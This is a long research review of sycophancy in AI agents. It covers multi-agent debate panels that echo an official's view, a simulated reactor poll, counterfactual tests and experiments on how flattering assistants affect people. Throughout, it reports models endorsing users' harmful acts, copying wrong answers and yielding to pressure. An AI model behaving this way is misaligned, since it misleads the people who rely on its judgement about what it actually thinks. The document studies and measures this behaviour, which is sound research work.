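Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *CONSENSAGENT*, propose repairing a debate when it shows signs of sycophancy. In one of their examples, two agents are told that Kristin and her son Justin visited her mother Carol, and are asked how Carol is related to Justin. One agent answers "grandmother" and the other "mother". After reading each other's answers, they swap. More often, an agent adopts the other's wrong answer with an almost identical explanation. In debates between GPT-4o and its smaller version GPT-4o mini, such behaviour made up 21% to 42% of exchanges across six sets of questions, excluding debates that ended in immediate agreement.

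A copied explanation is good evidence that an agent did no reasoning of its own. Checking for copied explanations misses an agent that yields but restates the same point in new words. Most of the cases described require a wrong final answer, so the check also misses agents that copy a right answer for no good reason.

CONSENSAGENT rewrites the question when most agents repeat their answers without reaching consensus, when most swap answers, or when agents copy another's answer along with its explanation. The debate then continues with the new version. The rewriter is a GPT-4o model with extra training on successful rewrites. To create these training examples, the researchers showed GPT-4o past debates along with the correct answers, asked it to identify what was wrong with the prompt, and kept the rewrite that led to the most right answers. The rewriter did not see the answers to the test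 questions.

Pitre and colleagues report that the system significantly outperformed single agents and ordinary debate on all six sets. The gain may come as much from clearer questions as from less sycophancy. When they analyzed wrong answers and failures to agree, they attributed half to agents misunderstanding the prompt and another 40% to ambiguous instructions.

The remedy would be risky in policy debates. One of their examples asks whether it is ethical to put metal pieces into a washing machine, and the answer key says no. The rewritten question asks whether the person considered the damage and whether the act shows negligence, which points towards the expected answer. A rewritten question about a road charge could point towards the official's view in the same way, and there would be no answer key to check it against. The system would also treat continued disagreement between a shopkeeper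 and a cyclist as a stalled debate.

### A panel with one convert

None of these debates began with an agent that had adopted a person's view, so applying their results to the official's panel is an inference. If the official wins over one agent and the panel then behaves like the groups in Ko and colleagues' experiment, the other agents will mostly hold out while supporters of the charge are a minority, then give way quickly once supporters are a majority. In that case, a developer who looked only at the round after the official spoke would underestimate her influence.

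Agents that come to agree with her would also make her opinion look better supported than it is. Once the shopkeeper and the economist have changed their minds, the delivery-driver agent sees three participants in favour, two of whom may only be repeating her in different words. An agent trying to be accurate could still mistake these for independent opinions, so telling the agents to care about accuracy, as Wynn and colleagues did, would not correct the error.

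Qian's results suggest that it matters who speaks first. If the agents state their positions before the human participant speaks, recent models will probably keep them through several rounds. If she speaks first, some agents may open with her view and defend it just as firmly, so no change of stance would be visible. Yao and colleagues found that sycophancy between agents grew in later rounds and recommend two or three rounds at most. A short debate limits the spread of a concession, but it doesn't stop agents from adopting her opinion in their opening statements.

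A developer could measure the spread by saving the debate just after the shopkeeper agent concedes. She would then replay the remaining rounds several times from the original transcript, and several times from a copy in which the shopkeeper's earlier statement replaces the concession. If the economist and the driver change their stance only when the transcript includes the concession, they are following the shopkeeper. If they change it in both versions, the more likely cause is the official's messages or the models' instability. The replays would not show whether the shopkeeper's reasons deserved to persuade them. A third version that keeps the concession but removes its reasons would show whether the other agents respond to the reasons at all.

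## Policy questions, where there is no answer key

When every agent on a panel ends up supporting the official's congestion charge, she will probably feel more confident in it. How much more confident she should be depends on whether the agents judged the charge on its merits or repeated her opinion, and the transcript may not show which they did.

### What five agreeing agents are worth

Suppose the panel has to judge whether the charge will cut traffic. The official thinks the odds are even, but she has told the agents that she expects it to work. Each of the five agents would judge correctly 70% of the time if left alone, and all five agree with her. These invented numbers illustrate how quickly agreement loses its value when agents echo the official.

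Suppose the agents judge independently, and each agrees with probability 0.7 if the charge will work and 0.3 if it won't. Each agreement then multiplies the odds that the charge will work by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The official starts at odds of 1 to 1, so five agreements raise them to about 69 to 1, and she should be 98.6% sure that the charge will work.

Now suppose that each agent echoes her half the time, whatever the truth, and judges for itself the other half. It agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 if the charge will work and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if it won't. Each agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.31, and five agreements multiply them by 3.8, so she should be 79% sure that the charge will work.

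The agents might also all echo her at once, for instance because they run on the same model and her opening remark sways either all of them or none. If they all echo her in half of debates, the probability that all five agree with her is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7⁵ = 0.584 if the charge will work and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ = 0.501 if it won't. Their agreement then raises the odds that the charge will work by a factor of only 1.17, so she should be 54% sure, up from 50% before she asked.

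| How the agents behave | Her confidence if all five agree | Her confidence if four agree and one dissents | How often all five agree with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge independently | 98.6% | 93% | 9% |
| Each echoes her half the time, separately | 79% | 56% | 28% |
| All echo her together half the time | 54% | 93% | 54% |

(The last column assumes that her view is right half the time.)

Once she suspects echoing, she can learn a lot from a single dissent. An agent that is echoing her never dissents, so a dissent must be the agent's own judgement and deserves full weight, while each agreement deserves little. If the agents echo separately, one dissent cancels about three agreements. If they echo jointly, one dissent proves that none of them was echoing in this debate, so the other four agreements regain their full weight. Her confidence in the policy is then 93%, compared with 54% if all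 five agents had agreed.

The last column suggests a rough check that needs no answer key. If five agents of this quality back her unanimously in more than half of her debates, they are unlikely to be judging independently. They might not be deferring to her, though, because copies of one model share their mistakes. Five copies that always gave the same answer would provide no more evidence than one agent, and their agreement would leave her 70% sure.

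The calculation also assumes that the question has a correct answer. The city will eventually learn whether traffic falls, but "right 70% of the time" has no clear meaning when the panel debates whether the charge is fair.

### Why the tests for factual questions fail

The experiments on exam questions had an answer key, so the researchers could tell whether an agent had given up a right answer or corrected a wrong one. Without a key, nobody can tell whether a shopkeeper agent that moves from opposing the charge to supporting it has made a mistake or corrected one.

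Agreement among agents is a poor substitute for an answer key. On an arithmetic problem, agents that work separately rarely make the same mistake, so a shared answer is probably right. On a policy question, a model may have a default opinion that all its copies share. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, answered eight two-sided questions on environmental and family policy without a persona. On six, it chose the same side every time or almost every time, although the South Korean public was divided on all eight. Six agents built on such a model may agree with an official merely because she shares its default opinion.

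Using a model as the judge is no safer, because it can mistake a well-worded capitulation for good reasoning. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how a debate proceeds separately from its conclusion.

### Measuring the process

Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, propose four measures of a debate's process. Their Virginia Tech team includes all three researchers behind CONSENSAGENT. In each round, every agent states a stance from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and a language model scores the agent's reasoning from 0 to 1.

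- Engagement = the average, over agents and rounds, of (reasoning score × size of the change in stance)
- Responsiveness = how often an agent moves closer to the other agents' average stance in the previous round, weighted by its reasoning score
- Influence asymmetry = 1 − H / log A, where A is the number of agents and H is the entropy of their shares of influence, a number that is largest when the shares are equal
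- Balance = (1 − largest fall in disagreement in one round / total fall) × (1 − number of reversals / (T − 2)), where T is the number of rounds and a reversal is a switch between shrinking and growing disagreement

An agent gains influence whenever another agent moves closer to the first agent's previous stance. Influence asymmetry is 0 if all agents have equal influence and 1 if one agent has all of it, and it rises slowly in between. In a debate with five participants, if an official had 60% of the influence and the others had 10% each, the score would be only about 0.24.

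Balance penalises sudden agreement. It is 0 if the spread of stances shrinks to nothing in a single round, and 0.75 if the spread shrinks in four equal steps. Two further measures describe the outcome. One is whether any agent would gain by changing its final stance, and the other is whether the agents are more satisfied at the end than at the start.

Pitre and colleagues examined two kinds of debate without an answer key. In the first, agents represented charities, private industry, public agencies and academia, drawing on interviews with people in those sectors about housing in Miami. They debated, for example, whether cities should ban development in coastal zones even if that reduced economic growth. In the second, agents played American senators, including Bernie Sanders and Tim Scott, and debated statements like those in the Political Compass, an online test of political views. The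 agents ran on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, all of which are now old. Each debate ended when the agents agreed or after five rounds.

To check the measures, the researchers instructed agents to misbehave in specific ways. When one agent dominated, evenness of influence fell by 83% and the other scores by 26% to 34%. Telling agents to agree without evidence lowered the scores more broadly: engagement fell by 64%, evenness of influence by 42%, balance by 38% and responsiveness by 31%. The study therefore has no separate measure of sycophancy. Engagement also fell by 81% when agents refused to change their stances at all, so a low engagement score could come from agents that agree too readily or from agents that never change their position.

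The researchers then tested whether people agreed with the measures. They sampled 60 pairs of debates from each subject, and three people judged which debate in each pair showed better deliberation. The average of the four measures matched their choice 72% to 75% of the time on city planning and 70% to 74% on politics, depending on the model. Choosing by whether the agents reached consensus matched it 51% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model acting as judge matched it 56% to 63% of the time.

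That is good evidence that consensus is a poor indicator of quality. The evidence for the measures themselves is weaker. With 60 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. More importantly, the researchers told the judges to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence, which are close to what the measures track, so some of the match between the judgments and the measures came from the instructions.

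A separate test used 100 exam questions, which, unlike policy questions, have an answer key. When most agents started with the wrong answer, debates with high process scores reached the right one 74% of the time, compared with 40% for debates with low scores. The correlation between process scores and correct answers was 0.52 to 0.57. Debates with very high scores sometimes did worse than those with moderate scores, possibly because agents that keep revising abandon right answers as well as wrong ones.

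The measures would not detect one of the most likely ways for an official to sway a panel. Suppose she speaks first and all five agents open with her view. If they kept it for five rounds, disagreement would never shrink, so the balance formula would give a perfect 1. Engagement would be 0, the same score that stubborn agents with five different opinions would get. Under the researchers' procedure, the debate would stop after the first round, leaving nothing to score. The researchers also assume that participants have no hierarchy and deserve equal influence, which does not describe a panel that includes a minister.

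### The reactor poll

A shopkeeper agent that moves towards the panel's average raises the panel's responsiveness, whether or not the other agents caused the move. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* tested whether the other agents usually cause such moves. The researchers put six agents in a discussion, three on each side of a policy question, and had each speak three times. In a control called a sealed monologue, the same agents spoke as often but saw only their own earlier turns.

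Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides during the debates, and most rooms went from an even split to a clear majority. Agents in sealed monologues, who did not hear the others, behaved nearly the same way. For five of the six models, the average final number of agents on each side differed between the two conditions by less than half an agent per room. Hearing the others affected individual rooms, mostly on the one question that divided the agents from the start, but much of the movement did not depend on discussion.

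The text of a debate did not reveal this either. Two other models scored the monologues at least as high as the debates for justification, respect and concern for the common good. If agents writing monologues in isolation drifted to the same side, they would also score as responsive under the measure of Pitre and colleagues, because each would move closer to others whose words it had never read.

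The researchers then turned to a deliberative poll that South Korea held in 2017 on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. A citizen panel took a survey three times: at the start, after studying arguments from both sides, and after deliberating for three days. The organisers published the records of the first survey without names. The researchers used them to build 498 agents, each with a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, and chose records so that the group matched the panel's mix of age, sex and initial opinion. The agents read short summaries of the arguments on both sides, then debated in 83 groups of six.

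The table gives the share who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

| | At the start | After the summaries | After the debate | After sealed monologues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
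| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

The agents' share did not match the real panel's at almost every stage. The three-day session barely changed the panel's share, while debate moved the agents' share by up to 18 points, and every model ended with a majority for halting. When asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming. Giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than 2 points closer to the panel, so memory of the outcome does not explain the mismatch.

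Sealed monologues again ended within 9 points of the debates for every model. The gap was largest for Claude Haiku 5.5, where debate probably had an effect, though it moved the agents further from the real panel.

In a separate test, each agent read one argument against its current side, and the researchers varied only the label on the argument. When the label attributed the argument to the agent's own last turn, 81% to 93% of agents switched sides. With no label, 36% to 91% switched, compared with 15% to 76% when the label was "an expert who has studied this issue" and 10% to 57% when it was another participant. The expert label was more persuasive than the participant label in five of the six models, which fits the results of Bajaj and Tiganj. But the expert and participant labels both made the argument less persuasive than no label did, perhaps because an unlabelled statement reads like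 part of the agent's briefing.

None of the labels named an official or a user, so the test cannot show how an agent would treat a minister. It does suggest that a minister's influence depends on where her words appear. Agents might easily ignore her as one more participant in the transcript, but the same argument could move most of the panel if it appeared unattributed in the opening brief.

Agents were much less likely to change sides when their prompt stated their position once. In the earlier policy debates, 0% to 27% of agents changed sides with such a line, compared with 40% to 50% without it. When the researchers hid an agent's own turns from the survey that measured its stance, much of the shift in stance returned. The line may therefore work because the agent stays consistent with what it has already written, or because it treats the line as an order. A developer could use such a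 line to help the shopkeeper agent resist pressure from the official, but it might make the agent equally resistant to her survey of customers.

The experiment's three short rounds only roughly reproduce a three-day session with experts and moderators. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which reduced conformity in the study by Soffer and colleagues. Neither limit probably undermines the finding that matters most for sycophancy, which is that an agent's change of stance after somebody speaks is weak evidence that the speaker caused it.

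### The counterfactual test

A developer can measure how the official's opinion affects the agents' stances by randomising it. She keeps the personas, model, question and speaking order fixed, and writes two versions of the official's message that differ only in the side taken. The program picks one version at random for each run and, after the last round, asks each agent privately for its stance. Agents that would have changed their stance anyway do so equally often, on average, with either version, so comparing the two sets of runs isolates the effect of the official's opinion.

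In an invented example, the developer runs 300 debates. The official favours the charge in 100, opposes it in 100 and gives no opinion in the other 100. The table shows how often each agent ends the debate in favour.

| Agent | She favours it | She opposes it | She gives no opinion | Gap between favouring and opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | 60% | 20% | 35% | 40 points |
| Cyclist | 95% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
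| Economist | 80% | 30% | 60% | 50 points |
| Delivery driver | 35% | 15% | 20% | 20 points |
| Bus passenger | 90% | 55% | 85% | 35 points |
| Average | 72% | 42% | 59% | 30 points |

If the official had run the panel only once, saying she was in favour, she would probably have seen three or four agents on her side and taken it as an endorsement. The comparison shows that her own opinion accounts for 30 of the points. The economist, whose view she might have trusted most, follows her opinion most. The cyclist's 5-point gap is within the margin of error, which is up to about 14 points for each gap.

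The gap also gives the echo rate needed for the five-agent calculation. Suppose an agent echoes her with probability e and otherwise supports the charge with probability s. It ends in favour with probability e + (1 − e)s when she favours the charge and (1 − e)s when she opposes it. The difference is e for any value of s. If five agents each separately echoed her 30% of the time, their unanimous support should leave her 90% sure that the charge will cut traffic, compared with 98.6% for independent agents. To learn whether they echo her together, the developer has to count how often all five follow her in the same debate.

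A gap between the two versions does not prove sycophancy, because a forecast from the official who runs the traffic department is itself some evidence. The developer can reduce this problem by having her state an opinion on fairness without reasons or a title, but this tests a narrower case than the real debate. If she does give reasons, the two versions contain different arguments, and the gap reflects both the influence of her opinion and the strength of her arguments.

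The final stances also don't show how much of her influence on the economist was direct and how much came through the shopkeeper, because concessions spread between agents. Her user label, her title and the position of her message at the start of the prompt could each have moved the agents, and separating these effects takes further runs that change one at a time.

A gap of zero is also ambiguous, because an agent that ignores everybody would produce the same result. The test therefore needs a second version in which the official presents her survey of customers, and a good agent should then change its position. Even without an answer key, somebody must decide in advance what evidence should change the shopkeeper's mind, and by how much.

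The test is also hard to run with live participants. A real official will not say exactly the same thing in every run, and she cannot argue sincerely against her own policy in half of them. A script or another model can take her place, but then the test no longer examines the live conversation it was meant to study. No published experiment seems to have run the test on a panel of agents debating policy with a live person.

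### What governments and international bodies have tried

The best-documented official trial comes from the United Nations University, a UN research institution. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) describes two personas. Amina is a refugee from Sudan living in a camp in Chad, and Abdalla is a commander in the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group in Sudan. Each draws on reports, news and cultural material that a program had collected about people like them. The personas were meant to let aid workers question a simulated refugee and negotiators practise on a simulated commander.

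To test accuracy, the university asked Amina 20 questions from four real surveys that were not in her library. She matched the most common real answer on 16. Twelve of the questions were yes-or-no questions, and the majority answer was yes on ten of them. In the transcripts, Amina never clearly answered no. She said yes to ten of the twelve and gave evasive answers to the other two. Her four mistakes included the two questions where the majority answer was no, which asked whether she had any education and whether her children had been in school in 2023. A persona that says yes to almost anything would have scored about as well. The test did not measure sycophancy, because the questioner gave no opinion.

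The exchanges with Abdalla raise a similar doubt. He first insists that military escorts for aid convoys are essential, but as soon as the negotiator proposes joint monitoring without a military presence, he calls it a pragmatic approach. Albrecht reads his answers as a calculated balance between resistance and conditional cooperation. The same answers could equally come from a model that accommodates whoever is speaking. If so, a negotiator who practised on him might expect too little resistance from a real commander.

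Albrecht also had the two personas discuss what would make life better in the region. Abdalla replied that Amina's perspective was very important and repeated her list of needs almost item by item. Albrecht found "surprising points of agreement", though Amina told Abdalla that he must act on his words. The surprising agreement is a reason to check for deference, but the exchange does not prove it. The opening question invited common ground, and a commander speaking in front of aid agencies might well say agreeable things. A better test would be to rerun the exchange with Amina asking for something Abdalla should refuse, such as the withdrawal of his unit.

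The university does not present the personas as a finished tool. Albrecht (2025), in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action*, reports that practitioners at a workshop objected to them. One asked why anyone would "present refugees as AI creations" when millions of refugees can tell their own stories, and others worried that the personas might play down real suffering. The United Nations University's description of the workshop still lists simulated community dialogues for testing policy among the possible uses.

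Other cases provide less evidence. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a research trial at the American policy institute, in which virtual stakeholders assessed a proposal against their main concerns and suggested changes. The method borrows from search algorithms that try small changes and keep those that improve the result. Easily pleased stakeholder agents would weaken this search, because if they all praised a proposal, their responses would not show what to improve.

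According to The Spectator Australia, British civil servants in the Department for Education, the Home Office and the Cabinet Office signed up to software from Nostrada.ai. It lets them try ideas on replicas built from politicians' social media posts, press quotes and speeches in parliament. Signing up does not show that the replicas influenced any decision. A replica that agreed too readily would mislead civil servants into thinking the minister will like an idea.

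The OECD's *AI in Government* page describes a study in which the United Arab Emirates government's behavioural science group tested whether AI personas could predict real opinions and found that they could mirror public sentiment. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* reports that the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, is developing a way to check whether models reproduce the spread of opinion within a group. A model could pass such a check and still give up those opinions under pressure from the person questioning it.

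Most documented official uses of AI in public deliberation involve summarising what real people have written, not debating with officials. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes tools that helped Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. Such tools can obscure disagreement.

No documented case shows an official panel of agents deferring to the person who ran it. That is weak reassurance, because the most fully documented trial did not test for it, and AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, warns that officials' everyday use of chatbots may be widespread but invisible. Weinberg writes that no established international standard or certification exists for AI tools in democratic deliberation, so a ministry that buys a panel of agents has no agreed test to require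 of the supplier.

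## What agreeable AI does to people who deliberate with it

An official whose panel drifts towards her opinion might come to no harm, because she could discount easy agreement or learn from the arguments that come with it. Any harm depends on how people respond to agreeable AI, which researchers have mostly studied with one person talking to one assistant. Their results look contradictory at first. Agreeable AI made people surer that they were right in one set of experiments, but drew them away from their first opinions in another.

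### A quarrel and an AI that takes sides

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorse their users' actions. They gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements describing harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. A language model then judged whether each answer endorsed the user's action.

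The headline result is that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, but this number seems to be an average of three figures in percentage points, not a ratio. On the advice requests, humans endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Humans did so 0% of the time, but only because the researchers had picked posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On the harmful statements, the models' rate was 47%. The advice requests are the fairest comparison because nobody selected them for human disapproval, and on these the models endorsed users more than twice as often as humans did.

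The three experiments with people had 2,405 American participants. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum in which readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the behaviour. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a past quarrel of their own with an AI for eight turns. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

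| Experiment | Change in feeling in the right | Change in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a machine-like reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply attributed to an AI or a person | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

(Each figure is the average after an endorsing reply minus the average after a disapproving one.)

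The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives. They knew more about their own quarrels than about an invented one, and they probably already had firmer opinions. An official defending her own proposal is in a similar position, so the third row is the better guide to how agreeable AI would affect her.

The replies affected the participants' letters to the other person in the quarrel as well as their ratings, which take little effort to give. After disapproving replies, 75% of the letters contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% after endorsing ones. The endorsing replies also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain the difference. In a debate about a road charge, the missing point of view would be the plumber's, who has to drive into the centre.

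### Thirty decisions and a chatbot that moderates

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a larger experiment with a different result. Each of 1,510 American adults made ten decisions from a set of 30. Participants divided money between a savings account and an investment fund, decided how much to give a stranger, and estimated a tax bill. One decision was about policy, and participants said how strongly they would support a measure that raised household incomes by $5,000 but caused 10% inflation.

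Participants first stated which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then gave their final answer straight away, and for others they talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before answering. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o and used one of two prompts. One imitated an ordinary consumer assistant. The other added an instruction to help the participant "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

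The researchers measured the distance between people who had leaned in opposite directions:

- Polarisation = (average final choice of people who leaned towards more) − (average final choice of people who leaned towards less)

The figures here are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely answers to each question normally vary. Without a chatbot, people who had leaned towards more and people who had leaned towards less ended 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a conversation with the ordinary chatbot, the first group chose 0.113 less and the second chose 0.103 more, which narrowed the gap by 0.216, about a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed it by only 0.033, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

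This was not because the ordinary chatbot was impartial. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it agreed with and flattered participants in all 30 decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and 82% predicted that such a chatbot would push people further apart.

This is probably because the other 38% of the considerations mattered more. Somebody who leans towards giving a stranger money has already thought of reasons to be generous, so a reminder that the money might get lost is more likely to be new to them. Two other findings support this explanation. On questions with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked to the ordinary chatbot. Random confusion could also have pulled choices towards the middle, but it would not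 have made answers more accurate. Across decisions and prompts, people moved back towards the middle less when more of the chatbot's points favoured their initial leaning.

The size of this relationship gives a rough idea of how much agreement is too much. Each extra percentage point of supporting considerations went with about 0.011 standard deviations more polarisation. The second prompt raised the share of supporting considerations from 62% to 77%, which predicts a change of about 0.17 standard deviations, close to the actual 0.18. If the line is extended a little further, the predicted effect on polarisation reaches zero when about 80% of the considerations support the user. Above that share, a chatbot would presumably begin to push people apart. This is an extrapolation from a line fitted across very different decisions, but a developer could count the points for and against the official's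 view in a panel's transcript and see how close the supporting share comes to 80%.

The chatbot may help an official less than it helped these participants. Before each decision, the researchers checked whether people had understood it. The chatbot had a moderating effect of 0.36 standard deviations on people who made a mistake on this check and 0.19 on the rest, though the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, part of the benefit came from explaining the question, which an official who has worked on a road charge for a year should not need.

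### How both results can be true

Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that endorsed the user with one that disapproved, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable AI with no AI. In the live chats about real quarrels, people's average rating for being in the right was about 5.2 after an endorsing conversation and 4.2 after a disapproving one. Nobody knows what their average would have been without a conversation. If it would have been 5.0, endorsement made them slightly more self-righteous and disapproval made them much less so. If it would have been 5.5, both conversations made them less self-righteous, and the agreeable AI had a moderating effect, as in the 30 decisions.

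Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they left out a neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. That is a sensible reason, but the omission means their experiments show how much the content of a reply matters, not whether people would be better off without the AI.

The studies also differed in how sycophantic the AI was. Cheng and colleagues designed their sycophantic AI to take the user's side, and in the first two experiments, outsiders had already blamed the user for the quarrel. The ordinary chatbot in the 30 decisions still raised many opposing points. When Conlon and Schwardmann reduced those points, most of the benefit disappeared, so both studies support the view that sycophancy pushes people towards what they already think. Their results differ only on whether an ordinary assistant does enough else to offset this.

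The kind of question probably also matters. In a quarrel, the model gets the facts from a user who tells only one side, and it can't check them. In most of the 30 decisions, the model had useful information to offer, such as how a lottery or an investment works. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference between moral and non-moral decisions, but the prompts for their moral decisions described everybody's interests. A debate on a road charge can involve both kinds of question, since forecasting its effects is like the investment decision and judging who deserves sympathy is like the quarrel.

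In the 30 decisions, people gave more moderate answers and were surer of them. People's certainty that they had chosen well rose after they used the ordinary chatbot, by 0.14 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer and by 0.12 on the rest. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further but seemed to reduce errors by less.

The studies also conflict on which replies people prefer. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% better than the disapproving ones and were more willing to return to the endorsing AI. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Perhaps people dislike both disapproval and excessive agreement, and commercial models are already close to the level of agreement they like best. If so, raters in preference training would reward sycophancy only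 up to a moderate level.

Neither study covers a policy that participants cared about. The single policy question among the 30 was hypothetical, and the only decision in which the chatbot seemed to polarise people was how much to pay for two bags of coffee. Conlon and Schwardmann describe a more relevant study by Rathje and colleagues, on four highly polarised political issues. Standard models did not change participants' attitudes, though models explicitly told to agree or disagree sometimes did. On questions where people already know most of the arguments, a mildly agreeable assistant may do neither harm nor good.

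### Feeling surer and thinking less

A panel is supposed to make an official examine her opinion, which she can do more or less carefully without changing it. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this process in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, in which 31 participants discussed three moral dilemmas with an AI. The study draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's account of how people in conversation protect each other's self-image. An AI can do this actively, by agreeing, or passively, by not raising a challenge. The researchers compared both forms with a neutral AI that did neither.

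The sycophantic AI made participants more confident in their decisions and less open-minded. They felt supported but found the conversations unproductive. The neutral AI made them uncomfortable at first but led to more flexible thinking. The study had only 31 participants, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain.

Most tests of sycophancy count agreement, so they miss passive sycophancy. A shopkeeper agent that still opposes the charge but stops mentioning lost customers after the official speaks would score as fully independent on every measure based on stance. The official would hear one fewer objection, and Cheng and colleagues' finding that people interpret neutral replies as approval suggests that she would also take the silence as assent.

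These experiments lasted minutes, and longer use may change how people seek advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,364 participants spent three weeks discussing personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. Participants generally preferred advice from friends and family to advice from AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The effect was small, appeared early and lasted. It seemed to come from feeling understood rather than greater certainty. A minister who starts to prefer her AI panel to the trade association, because she feels the panel understands her better, would lose the advice of people who have a reason to disagree with her.

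### Why plain agreement is convincing

People might protect themselves by noticing when an AI flatters them. To test how this works, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss driverless cars with an assistant and varied its position separately from its tone. The assistant adapted its position to the participant's in half of the conversations and kept to a balanced view in the other half. Its tone was either complimentary or neutral.

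Adapting its position to the user's made a complimentary assistant seem less authentic and lowered trust, but it made a neutral assistant seem more authentic and raised trust. Sun and Wang had expected that compliments and adaptation might interact. People tend to accept one friendly signal at face value, but several at once can make them question the speaker's motives. An assistant that calls a worry about safety "thoughtful" and then adopts it looks insincere, while one that adopts it without the praise seems to have listened. Agreement also made people feel less pushed, and so less inclined to resist.

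This result complicates panel design because a developer can fix the most obvious fault of sycophantic models, their gushing, with one line in the prompt asking for a sober, professional tone. If the agents still drift towards the official's view, she has lost a sign that might have warned her. A persona may add to the effect. The assistant in this experiment began from a balanced view, but a shopkeeper agent begins as an opponent, and an opponent's concession usually counts for more than a neutral party's agreement. No experiment here tests whether a persona adds to the effect in this way.

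An assistant can also change how much people trust it without changing their views. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Sun and Wang's participants held largely the same attitudes to driverless cars after the conversation as before, but how much they would rely on the assistant changed. That reliance matters more on the next question, when they know less.

Knowing that an AI wrote a reply does not seem to protect people much from its influence. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, people trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it changed their judgement just as much as when they thought a person wrote it. The participants who saw the adviser as more objective were the most affected, and people often called the sycophantic AI "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their views. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*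 (2026) reports that explicit warnings also changed what people thought of a sycophantic AI but not how much it influenced them. A banner above the panel warning that agents tend to agree with the user would probably make the official more sceptical in general, but no better at judging the particular argument in front of her.

People often don't notice that an AI is being sycophantic. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices used an assistant to look for faults in machine-learning models. The highly sycophantic version reinforced their misconceptions, and they relied on it too much and did worse at the task. Most said they had not noticed any sycophancy. This fits poorly with one of Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestions, that people learn to discount an AI's politeness the way employers discount glowing references. Discounting requires some idea of what an honest answer would look like, and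 a novice lacks it. An official is rarely a novice in her own department's business, but she may well be one in retail economics, which the shopkeeper agent is there to cover.

### When people are outnumbered by agents

In all of these experiments the AI adapts to a person, or fails to. In a mixed group, people can also adapt to the agents. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put 24 participants into a game in which agents made up between none and three-quarters of the group. In each of 40 rounds, the program paired members at random, and both partners described the same abstract shape in words. Each then saw the other's description and a score for how similar the two were. Over time such groups tend to settle on a shared description.

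To find out who was adapting to whom, the researchers turned every description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured distances between the lists:

- Movement = (distance from a member's first description to the other side's average first description) − (distance from the member's last description to that same average)

In an invented example, a person first writes "a rabbit sitting down", which is 0.9 from the agents' typical opening. By the last round she writes "a triangle above a square", which is 0.3 from it, so she has moved 0.6 towards the agents.

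| Agents among the 24 members | Similarity of final descriptions | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | – |
| 3 | 0.75 | Agents, but within the noise |
| 8 | 0.53 | Humans |
| 12 | 0.59 | Humans |
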